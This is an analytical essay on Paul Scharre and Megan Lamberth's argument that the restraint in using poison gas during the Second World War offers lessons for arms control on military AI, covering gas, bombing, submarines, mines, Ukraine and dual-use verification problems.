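# Poison gas as a precedent for rules on military AI: the argument of Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth

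## The 2022 report and its conditions for restraint

Arms control is any restraint that states agree on, by treaty or tacitly, in developing, making, holding or using a weapon. States usually fail to agree and compete instead. Restraint would help most during an arms race or a war, which is also when rivals trust each other least. Poison gas is one exception. Armies used it heavily in the First World War but mostly held it back in the Second, even while they bombed one another's cities. People who want rules for military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) have studied gas, among other cases, for clues about what makes states keep to a rule.

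In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth review dozens of attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, and ask which military uses of AI states could agree to limit. They think states probably can't agree to ban all of them but may be able to agree on narrower limits. Gas is only one of their cases, and they think the closest analogy to AI is the militarization of industrial technology around 1900, when diplomats met repeatedly to contain the new weapons. Gas matters to their argument because enemies in a total war kept to a limit on its use, a restraint Scharre and Lamberth call "astonishing".

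Scharre is a vice president and the director of research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Lamberth was an associate fellow in CNAS's technology programme and had left by the time the report came out. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views are Scharre and Lamberth's own. They acknowledge that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, helped to fund the work.

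Much of the historical argument is older than the report. Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. One chapter, "The Pope and the Crossbow", surveys the mixed history of arms control. Its title refers to a medieval papal ban on using crossbows against Christians, which failed completely. According to Defense.info's 2018 review of the book, Scharre argues that a ban's success depends on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it seems, and how many actors have to cooperate. The 2022 report includes all three factors in a longer list.

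### Two earlier lists and a table

The longer list builds on the work of two legal scholars. Sean Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his earlier model, in which six traits make a weapon easier or harder to regulate. The traits are effectiveness, novelty, deployment (how far armies have already built the weapon into their operations), medical compatibility (whether field hospitals can treat the wounds), disruptiveness (whether it upsets the existing balance of power) and notoriety, or public disapproval.

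In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Rebecca Crootof (2015) takes up the narrower question of what makes an outright ban succeed and finds eight factors. The first four are whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its effects are inherently indiscriminate, whether it works well, and whether armies have other means to the same end. The others are a clear and narrow prohibition, earlier regulation of similar weapons, public concern and campaigning, and commitment from enough of the states that matter.

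Scharre and Lamberth, who thank Crootof for comments on their draft, summarise her as finding that states more readily ban weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Crootof is more cautious. She doubts that the unnecessary suffering argument does much to get a weapon banned, because advocates have made it for nearly every modern ban, successful or not, and states disagree in good faith about which weapons it fits. She thinks gruesome injuries help indirectly, when they stir up public concern. The difference matters because horror is one of the two factors on which the 2022 scheme rests.

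The scheme also has no separate category for public campaigning, which both earlier lists include. Scharre and Lamberth instead emphasize whether armies can follow a rule in practice, whether each side can see that the other is following it, and what each side fears will happen if it breaks the rule.

Their evidence is a set of historical case studies and a summary table taken from Scharre's 2020 doctoral dissertation. Of the table's 44 rows, 37 cover legally binding rules, three cover non-binding arrangements, three cover tacit restraint, and one covers submarine bans that never came into force. Scharre and Lamberth judge success by whether states keep to a restriction, even an unwritten one, so a treaty that states sign and then ignore counts as a failure.

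Three of the rows trace the record on gas:

- The 1899 Hague Declaration banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The verdict is that it failed, because armies used gas in the First World War.
- The Geneva Protocol is the 1925 treaty that bans the use in war, but not the possession, of chemical and bacteriological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth judge it "largely successful" in restraining battlefield use in the Second World War.
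- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the 1993 treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, with inspections. They rate it "generally successful, with some exceptions".

A success rate calculated from the table would be misleading, because some treaties appear in more than one row and some rows combine half a dozen treaties. The Hague rules against poison in general have a separate row and are rated "successful", although most people would consider gas a poison and both sides used it in quantity a few years later. A ban can also count as "successful" because there was little demand for the weapon. The ban on weapons on the moon has held, but no state has had a pressing reason to put any there.

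### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth sort their conditions under two headings. The first, desirability, is how much states want to restrain a weapon, and it depends on the weapon's horribleness weighed against its military value. Horribleness includes cruel injury, indiscriminate harm, and danger to stability or to the social order. Even the crossbow fits this definition, because a commoner with little training could kill a knight with one. Military value is how much a state believes the weapon adds to its ability to win, and the authors rank it as the most important influence on desirability. Each state weighs its wish to keep the weapon against its wish that its enemies not use it.

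Once a war has begun, the balance needs something to hold it in place, and for Scharre and Lamberth that is reciprocity. Each side holds back because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. They are blunt about this: in the heat of war, armies fear the enemy's reprisal and not the world's disapproval. (Elsewhere they soften the point a little and allow that a state's own sense of proper conduct can restrain it too.)

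The second heading, feasibility, covers whether restraint can work if states want it. It has four parts, and Scharre and Lamberth treat clarity as central. States need a rule that they all interpret the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a rule so simple that enemies can settle on it without talking, and "no gas" is the standard example. A rule that allowed a little gas, or gas against some targets, would leave each side to decide where the limit was and to suspect the other of exceeding it.

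Militaries must also be able to obey the rule. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed to limits on submarines and bombers, but these limits proved very hard to follow in combat and broke down.

States also have to be able to check each other's compliance. This may require inspectors, especially for weapons that a state can build in secret, but satellites or ordinary intelligence are enough when a weapon is hard to hide. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size of the major navies, had no verification clause, perhaps because its parties assumed they could watch one another's battleships being built.

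The last condition is the number of states that must agree to a rule, and fewer is better. The United States and the Soviet Union maintained several treaties with complicated rules during the Cold War. Only two parties had to agree, and the rules applied to peacetime arsenals, where the pressure to cheat is lower than in battle.

Path dependence and time also affect the conditions under both headings. Path dependence means that a new rule is more likely to succeed where it builds on an old one. Bans on gas drew on a very old aversion to poison, and the 1997 ban on land mines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier to achieve. Over time, a weapon can become more valuable, as aircraft did, or more disreputable, as gas did. The people who write the rules may also fail to foresee how a weapon will be used. The Hague delegates of 1899 banned gas in projectiles but did not think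 of canisters, which Germany later opened by hand at the front.

The report's conditions for restraint are usually shortened to three: a clear line, a weapon with low value relative to its horror, and fear of retaliation. Scharre and Lamberth place the first under feasibility and the other two under desirability. The short version omits the ability to obey, verification, the number of states, and the effects of precedent and time.

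Leaving detection out of the test makes little difference for gas. An army can obey an order not to fire gas shells, and troops know when they are under gas attack, so nobody needed inspectors to find out that the other side had broken the rule. But if a state expects its violation to go unnoticed, the threat of retaliation in kind does little to stop it. A weapon whose use is hard to detect could therefore pass the three-part test and still fail the full one.

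Scharre and Lamberth do not say how much each condition matters, only that restraint is most likely when desirability and feasibility are both high. Crootof likewise declines to rank her eight factors. The scheme therefore works better as a checklist than as a way of forecasting.

### The scheme applied to other weapons

Nuclear weapons show how much military value matters. They are more horrible than gas because they kill more civilians, cause more suffering and do lasting damage to the environment. But they also give their owners a decisive advantage, which Scharre and Lamberth say is why worldwide nuclear disarmament has failed. Nine countries still have more than 12,000 nuclear weapons between them, and the states that have agreed to ban the weapons are not the ones that rely on them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

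Most states have given up gas even though it is useful in war. Even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight. Scharre and Lamberth argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted. For most states, the added suffering and the prospect of retaliation in kind outweigh the advantage. Gas therefore fits badly with the rule that M. W. Royse, whom Crootof quotes, drew from the Hague conferences in 1928, that the more efficient a weapon was, the less likely states were to restrict it.

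States have also limited the testing, number and spread of nuclear weapons, despite the weapons' high value. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, but today there are nine. Applying the scheme to different rules about the same weapon therefore leads to different conclusions, and a conclusion about a total ban is little guide to the prospects of a partial one.

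Blinding lasers are the opposite case, a ban that required its parties to give up very little. In 1995 states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus and now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The protocol forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover lasers that blind someone by accident during other legitimate uses, or "dazzlers", which blind temporarily. American troops used dazzlers in Iraq in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

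Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is hard to say why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. They credit the success of the ban on blinding lasers partly to its narrow scope, since armies can still use lasers to disable an enemy temporarily. They also think it helped that the drafters based the rule on a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, which would have become outdated. Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) disagrees with campaigners who treat the ban as a model for autonomous weapons. This caution seems right, because a state that keeps a close substitute has given up little, so its compliance is weak evidence that it would give up a weapon it could not replace.

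Rules on land mines have been drafted both as limits on use and as a complete ban. The CCW's 1980 rules left mines legal and told armies where and how they could lay them, for instance in marked minefields away from towns. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 instead commits its parties "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 uses the same wording for cluster munitions.

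The exceptions are in the definitions. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even when they carry devices that will kill a person who tampers with them. The 2008 ban exempts a munition that scatters explosive submunitions if it holds fewer than ten and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can pick out a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia made sure that the final wording exempted one of its artillery shells, which releases two anti-tank submunitions. Scharre and Lamberth consider this skilful drafting because the public rule stays simple enough to attach a stigma to the weapon, while the definitions contain the compromises that won governments' support. They add that this approach suits weapons that already exist, because nobody can draft reliable exceptions for a technology whose form is still unknown.

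It is harder to tell how much the simple wording achieved, because the later treaties also banned production and stockpiling, which the 1980 rules did not, and only willing states joined them. By 2022 the mine treaty had 164 members and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China had not joined. Crootof would hesitate to call any ban successful if the states that make and use the weapon remain outside it.

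### Whether it matters that a rule is law

Scharre and Lamberth claim that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing" on whether it succeeds. States broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second. But states have also followed arrangements with no legal force, such as the Australia Group, formed in 1985, whose members restrict exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union refrained from racing to build anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any agreement.

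The table gives their claim only weak support. Five of its 37 binding rules are judged outright failures and none of the six non-binding or tacit ones are, but tacit restraint is recorded only when it works, because an understanding that never formed leaves nothing to record. The three non-binding arrangements are all export controls, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that members of such groups have their own reasons to comply. Gas is better evidence for the claim, because binding rules against it existed before both world wars and armies behaved quite differently in the two.

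This claim is in some tension with what Scharre and Lamberth write about coordination. They say that formal agreements help states reach clarity about what a rule permits, and clarity is one of their own conditions for success. The two views are compatible if a treaty's text is considered separately from its binding force, since a public text can give enemies a shared limit whether or not a court enforces it. On that reading, the Geneva Protocol helped because it made "no gas" explicit, and states enforced the rule through reciprocity. Several major powers wrote reciprocity into their acceptance of the protocol, declaring that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it.

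Even so, "little to no bearing" goes too far for peacetime. Crootof argues that a ban can make itself more effective by changing how people see the weapon. Military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as unlawful because they are indiscriminate, rather than because a treaty forbids them. Lena Trabucco, of the Centre for Military Studies at the University of Copenhagen, sees the CWC as proof that strong institutions and a taboo can strengthen the law. She sees the rules on expanding bullets as a sign of how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak.

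The CWC obliges its members to destroy their stocks, and by 2022 they had destroyed 99 per cent of the chemical weapons they had declared, with international inspectors verifying the destruction. A tacit understanding is unlikely to have provided for this. The convention did not stop Syria, which used gas both before and after joining, against people who could not retaliate with gas.

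## Why gas was held back in the Second World War and city bombing was not

Every major power except the United States and Japan ratified the 1899 Hague Declaration on gas projectiles. Mattox (2020) explains in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* that the declaration covered only wars among its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined the fighting.

Armies began experimenting with gas within weeks of the war starting in 1914. French troops threw tear gas grenades, which French police had earlier used to catch a gang of bank robbers, but in the open the gas drifted away. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 shells of tear gas at the Russians, but it was so cold that the gas turned to liquid.

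The first successful large gas attack came at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, when German soldiers released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters. The cloud injured or killed 6,000 French troops, and the others fled. It also hurt many Germans, and the German infantry hesitated to follow the gas into the gap. When France and Britain protested, Germany answered that the Hague declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct, though they point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. The British copied the method a few months later at Loos, where the wind blew the chlorine back over their own lines. Before long both sides were firing gas from artillery.

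Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the war's 17 million dead. Mattox puts total gas casualties at about 1.29 million, of whom some 93 per cent survived.

The Geneva Protocol closed the canister loophole in 1925, but the major powers' reservations reduced it to a promise not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, but both kept their weapons. They, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. Apart from Japan's attacks in China and a few isolated incidents in Poland, the stocks stayed in storage.

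### What had changed since 1915

Treaties banned gas in both wars, so Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference in its use to what commanders knew. In 1915 nobody knew what gas would do, and generals were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches. Erich von Falkenhayn, who led the German General Staff, later wrote that ordinary weapons had often "failed completely" there. He also liked that gas would not overtax German industry. Germany also feared that France would get gas weapons first, perhaps because American newspapers had wrongly reported that the French had a poison gas shell. By 1939 armies knew that gas killed few soldiers who had protective equipment and that it had not decided the last war.

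More than one thing had changed between the wars, which limits this comparison. In April 1915 Germany had the world's most advanced chemical industry, and no enemy had yet shown that it could reply with lethal gas. Some Germans did expect a reply. The officer Rudolf Binding wrote in his diary after Ypres that the world would rage and then "imitate us". In 1939 each side knew that the other could reply with gas at once. Commanders therefore had two new reasons to hold back, and we can't determine how much each mattered by comparing the two wars.

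Scharre and Lamberth are also inconsistent about how useful gas is. In their general discussion they treat it as a useful weapon, but in their case study they say both sides in the Second World War expected no significant military advantage from it.

The wartime documents cited in Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) mostly support the first view. In a 1939 review, the British expected armies to use chemical troops more than they had in the previous war, and after trials that December, officials called gas "a potential weapon of great value". Herman Ochsner, the head of German chemical warfare, thought the side attacking with gas had the advantage even when both sides were equally prepared, because it could choose the time and place. As late as July 1944, British planners thought gas might help them break through if the advance stalled in Italy or France.

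Both views can be right if one is about a surprise attack and the other about a long war. A surprise gas attack might well win ground, but a long gas war, in which both sides had masks and could hit each other's ports and cities, would probably leave neither better off. In that case gas had little value largely because the enemy would retaliate, so low military value and fear of retaliation are not separate causes here. Gas would be much more useful to a state that expected no retaliation.

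### Why the limits on bombing gave way

City bombing is a better comparison because it involved the same war, enemies and leaders. Scharre and Lamberth argue that bombing cities was about as horrible as gas, did little to win the war and was just as open to retaliation. British and German leaders both wanted to avoid it. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet had recommended dropping explosives and gas on cities together, but by late 1940 Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities with explosives and not gas.

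The limits on bombing broke down in stages. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Germany still bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended. Poland retaliated with one air raid, on a German factory. Hitler was more careful with Britain. After German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam in May 1940 (Allied newspapers reported 30,000), Britain widened its bombing to industrial targets in Germany, which in practice meant hitting the cities around them. On the night of 24 August, German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain then bombed Berlin, and Germany began the Blitz.

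For Scharre and Lamberth, the main difference is that bombing had no focal point like "no gas". Schelling listed other limits on gas that enemies might have tried: gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defender, gas only with a warning. Some might have been fairer or more sensible, but if one side had at first guessed the other's rule wrong, the chance of any limit might have been lost. Bombing had no obvious stopping place, and governments allowed attacks on ships, then on military targets on land, and finally on cities.

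Gas was also easier to control than bombing. A government could keep its gas in central depots and know that none would reach the enemy without an order. It couldn't do that with bombers that were already flying missions every night, and a navigator's mistake was enough to put bombs on London.

Submarines had the same problem in a worse form. The rules agreed in 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. A surfaced submarine was easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships, which could also radio a submarine's position to the navy. Hitler ordered his fleet to obey the rules on 3 September 1939 and relaxed the order within weeks.

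#### Accidents with gas

The story of the lost bombers is more complicated in Legro's account. Twelve aircraft aiming at factories and refineries about twenty miles east of London did light damage and killed four people. Churchill had good reason to suspect a mistake, but he had also asked in July for plans to bomb Berlin, to be ready by 1 September. Three months before the German raid, on the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers had hit Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and Britain approved a wider offensive four days later. Germany did not retaliate at the time, and Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had acted rashly or that the air force had acted on its own.

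There were accidents with gas too, and none of them led to a gas war:

- In 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors decided that there was not enough evidence.
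- In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Some 1,000 civilians died in the raid and the contamination, as did soldiers. The Allies censored the medical reports.
- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and the gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

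These cases count against part of Scharre and Lamberth's explanation. They say that using gas crossed a clear threshold and demonstrated a decision to escalate, but governments that learned of gas on the battlefield tried hard to conclude that nobody had made such a decision. Still, the simple rule against gas may have made that conclusion easier to reach. With no permitted gas attacks taking place, a single gas cloud could pass as a freak event, whereas bombs on London looked like the next step in a campaign that was already growing.

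Legro himself attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The Royal Air Force had spent twenty years preparing to break an enemy's morale from the air, so in 1940 its officers advised bombing and Churchill had a force ready to do it. The German air force had prepared mainly to support the army. Neither army wanted gas. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it, and German officers thought it would slow a war of rapid movement.

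Legro tests this idea against three rivals in seven episodes from the war. It fits all seven, and the best rival fits three. Two of the episodes involve submarines. On the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders, killing 112 people. That December a British submarine surfaced to stop the German liner *Bremen*, as the rules required, but the liner escaped when an aircraft appeared. To obey the rule, the British captain had to give up a target he could lawfully have torpedoed because it was a troopship.

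The perfect score is somewhat suspect, because Legro chose the episodes and also judged each service's culture. Culture also explains Germany's restraint in May 1940 better than it explains the Blitz in September, which the same air force carried out. But unlike Scharre and Lamberth's conditions, it does explain why two governments facing similar breaches of the same limit reacted so differently. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the escalation to "accident, miscalculation, and emotion", but Churchill's plans from July suggest it was more deliberate than that.

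### Victims who could not reply

If fear of retaliation restrained states, they should have used gas mainly against people who could not retaliate, and this is largely what happened. Scharre and Lamberth observe that Germany never used gas extensively against a power that could retaliate in kind, but murdered prisoners with it during the Holocaust. Those killings did not happen in battle, so they are weak evidence about deterrence between armies, but they make it hard to believe that moral scruples about gas restrained Hitler.

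Scharre and Lamberth's gas case study omits Ethiopia, one of the clearest examples, which the political scientist Richard Price discusses in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. In 1935 and 1936, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians, who had no gas of their own and almost no protection. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol, which was in force at the time, and the rule "no gas" was as simple then as it was in 1940.

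Scharre and Lamberth also say too little about Japan's war in China. They write that Japan used gas there "in small amounts". The Japanese historians Yoshiaki Yoshimi and Seiya Matsuno found authorisations for 375 separate uses in the battle of Wuhan alone, between August and October 1938, and Chinese counts for the whole war come to about 2,000 attacks. Many of these involved irritants, and the quantities were small compared with those of the First World War, but "small amounts" is misleading because Japan used gas for years.

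Legro reports that by 1942 British officials had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but the army preferred to ignore it because retaliation might bring Japanese gas attacks on India. In this case, fear of retaliation protected the violator. When Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would answer any German gas attack on Soviet troops, his chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because they could not check a Soviet claim that one had taken place. Gas is harder to detect for an ally that has promised to retaliate than for the army under attack.

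This comparison has the same weakness as the one between the two world wars. People who could not retaliate with gas usually had no masks either, so gas was more effective against them as well as safer to use. Prejudice may also have played a part. In a 1919 memorandum that Mattox quotes, Churchill favoured using gas against "uncivilised tribes", though he added that it need not be the deadliest kind. But Scharre and Lamberth say that both sides used chemical weapons extensively in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. If so, the prospect of retaliation did not stop the exchange.

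### Deterrence, unreadiness and taboo

In a 1984 article on chemical weapons and deterrence, the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon attributed much of the restraint in the Second World War to fear of retaliation and to the armies' being unprepared for gas warfare. Some of Legro's evidence supports him. Late in 1940, British commanders in the Middle East heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, by then a front against British forces, and suggested threatening to retaliate. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and it decided to keep quiet if Italy did use gas. This kind of deterrence depended on the enemy not finding out how unprepared Britain was.

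Legro replies that strategic caution does not explain everything. In 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the British chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence that Japan had used gas. When the chiefs considered using gas themselves that year, the air force led the resistance because it did not want to give up bomb loads of the explosives and incendiaries it trusted.

Price puts more weight on the taboo. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence alone cannot explain why chemical weapons were not used, and that norms are a significant part of the explanation. In a wartime example mentioned by Legro, the Allies burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same purpose. Fear of retaliation may explain why states observed a limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit ruled out gas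 and allowed fire. Part of the answer may be the old aversion to poison, which Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, connects with treachery and invisible harm.

In *taboo or not taboo 2* (2013), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Price doubts that dying from gas is intrinsically worse than dying from other weapons, and he accepts that condemning gas has helped to make conventional weapons seem normal. He still thinks the taboo is worth upholding. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, a BackStory radio interview, he describes how states that used gas but would not admit it reinforced the idea that using it was aberrant. The long record of non-use then strengthened the rule.

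Scharre and Lamberth would accept much of this for the years after 1945, when, they say, the record of the war itself strengthened the feeling against gas. The case for the taboo is weaker for the war years. The British records that Legro cites are mostly about whether gas would work, who would retaliate and what it would displace. The taboo looks stronger in 2013. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that the Syrian government's gas attack moved the United States and others to act after more than 100,000 casualties from the civil war had failed to do so.

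### Chemical agents in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine is a new test of the retaliation condition, because the victim is a modern army with masks. In May 2024 the US State Department concluded that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and riot control agents as a method of warfare. That November the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported finding the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. It did not say who was responsible. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said Russian use had become widespread, and the Dutch defence minister linked at least three deaths to it. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

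The irritants are reportedly used to drive soldiers out of their trenches and into the open, where ordinary weapons can kill them. This is a real military use against troops with protective equipment, and it counts against the claim that states gave up gas because it did not help them. It also suggests that a "no gas" rule is less clear for milder chemicals, since police may lawfully use some of the same irritants at home.

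Ukraine has no chemical weapons to retaliate with, and officially neither does any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. By requiring members to destroy their stocks, the convention removed the threat that Scharre and Lamberth think kept gas off the battlefield in 1940. Other punishments have to replace that threat, and Mattox lists economic sanctions and cruise missile strikes as the ones states have chosen in recent decades. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 and 2018 after gas attacks there, but no government has been willing to do the same to Russia, which has nuclear weapons and was already under heavy sanctions. The findings from Ukraine are therefore roughly what we would expect if restraint depends on fear of retaliation in kind. That fear explains less well why the findings concern irritants and a choking agent rather than the far deadlier nerve agents.

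## Whether the conditions hold for AI as a general-purpose technology

Scharre and Lamberth do not expect states to keep AI out of war. They class AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine as a general-purpose technology, which has very many uses and is not itself a weapon. AI as a whole does badly on nearly all the conditions they draw from history, but they see more hope for rules on particular uses.

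### "No AI" and "no gas"

"No AI" fails as a focal point, even if states want such a rule, because governments have no shared definition of AI, whereas soldiers know what gas is. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Even governments that wanted that rule would have struggled to say whether it allowed an army to move troops by civilian railway or merchant steamship, or to have weapons made in factories.

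Governments instead regulated particular products of industry, including exploding bullets and gas, which came from chemistry, and submarines and aircraft, which relied on the internal combustion engine. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an updated version of the report, that none of those treaties tried to stop the underlying science from spreading. Some of the rules failed because of how the weapons worked in battle, not because the weapons were hard to define.

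Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines or military aircraft might have succeeded where limits on their use did not. This seems doubtful, since their table includes submarine bans that never came into force. A complete ban is easier to understand and obey, but it requires navies to give up more.

The balance between military value and horror is also unfavorable to limits on AI. Many armed forces expect AI to be "game-changing", and they will be slow to give up something that might win a war. Many of its uses would also be dull, such as predicting when an engine needs maintenance, sorting images, and planning deliveries. These uses could matter a great deal in a war because they help forces get ready sooner and decide faster, but they don't injure anyone in a new or cruel way.

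Armed forces may be wrong about AI's value. In *AI & Warfare*, a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast interview, Scharre put American military spending on AI at about 1 per cent of the defence budget and said it was "not even a priority". Experience could lower expectations, as it did with gas, or raise them, as it did with aircraft. But by the time states know how useful AI is, they may have built it into their forces, which would make it harder to remove.

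### Retaliation and accidents

Scharre and Lamberth say little about whether a threat to answer in kind would restrain military use of AI. With gas, the threat works because a gas war leaves the side that started it worse off. Such a threat restrains a state only if the harm it would suffer once both sides are using the weapon is greater than what it would gain by using the weapon before its enemy can respond. In a long gas war that harm is large, because both armies have to fight in masks and both sides' cities are exposed.

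For AI in logistics or intelligence, *c* may be close to zero. Each side can use AI to run its own forces better whether or not the other does the same, so "if you use it, we will too" is hardly a threat and may even be a reason to adopt AI first. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) expect commanders to conclude that faster and cheaper systems should replace human operators, and they note that refusing to adopt them may look irresponsible.

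Fear of accidents might provide some restraint instead. A government may suffer if its own system misfires, whatever its enemy has done, so it has a reason to be careful even without a threat. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a warning from the policy researcher Chris Meserole that an AI accident that looks like an attack would be very hard to de-escalate. The Allied commander at Anzio could explain the drifting gas because both sides understood how a shell could hit a store of munitions, but a government may be unable to explain why its AI system failed or to promise that it won't fail again.

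This fear is a reason to make AI safer, but a weaker reason to do without it, because the country that adopts AI gets the military benefit while both sides share the risk. The best proposals based on it are therefore modest and would not require either side to give up weapons. The 2023 article suggests an agreement on how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave near one another, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the Carnegie Council interview, Scharre recalls that the United States shared permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with its rivals.

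The last difficulty is the number of states that would have to comply. In the Second World War, restraint with gas depended on a handful of powers with large stocks. AI is spreading through civilian industry, so a rule on AI in general would need very many governments, and Scharre and Lamberth doubt that anyone can "bottle up" the technology. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the United States and China go first and others follow. That might work for a narrow rule, but it doesn't settle what "no AI" would mean.

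### Banning a use without banning the science

The best reply is that chemistry also has both civilian and military uses, yet governments banned gas without giving up fertiliser or dyes. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that the industrial-age bans did not need to limit civilian use to succeed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how this can work. Its Article II, which the Alva Myrdal Centre reproduces, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on a disarmament blog, explains that the drafters wanted to cover chemicals not yet invented.

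Governments and inspectors then use three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to look. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists. Members declare relevant activities every year, and inspectors visit industrial sites to check the declarations. The UK government collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. It also requires a licence to make, hold or use certain very toxic chemicals.

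The definition would carry over to software quite well. A treaty could forbid systems designed or used for a stated purpose, whatever technique they rely on, so diplomats would not have to agree on what AI is. The ban on blinding lasers works in a similar way.

The checks used for chemical weapons would work much less well for AI. If a factory holds far more of a precursor than its business needs, the excess is evidence of what the owner intends. There is no such evidence with software, because copies cost almost nothing and the same image-recognition model can help a farmer or an artillery officer. Troops also recognise a gas attack, but they may not know whether software chose them as a target.

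Even the chemical treaty has this problem with chlorine, and most AI would be in the same position. As the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains, chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules and industry uses it all over the world, yet attackers have recently used it as a weapon. The treaty bans such attacks, but its routine declarations are not designed to track every tank of chlorine.

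### When dual-use technology defeats arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that the difficulty of limiting a dual-use technology depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspections to detect cheating. But if the technology is widely used, close inspections reveal other military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say a technology with both problems falls into a "dead zone".

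| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: satellites could check the limits | Warships between the world wars: states relied on their own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states accepted inspectors | Anti-satellite weapons, armed drones, cyber weapons: no agreement |

They test the idea on 24 technologies, some of which change category over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were in silos, unlike space rockets, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Satellites, by contrast, became harder to limit as they took on more jobs. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and three rounds of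 talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

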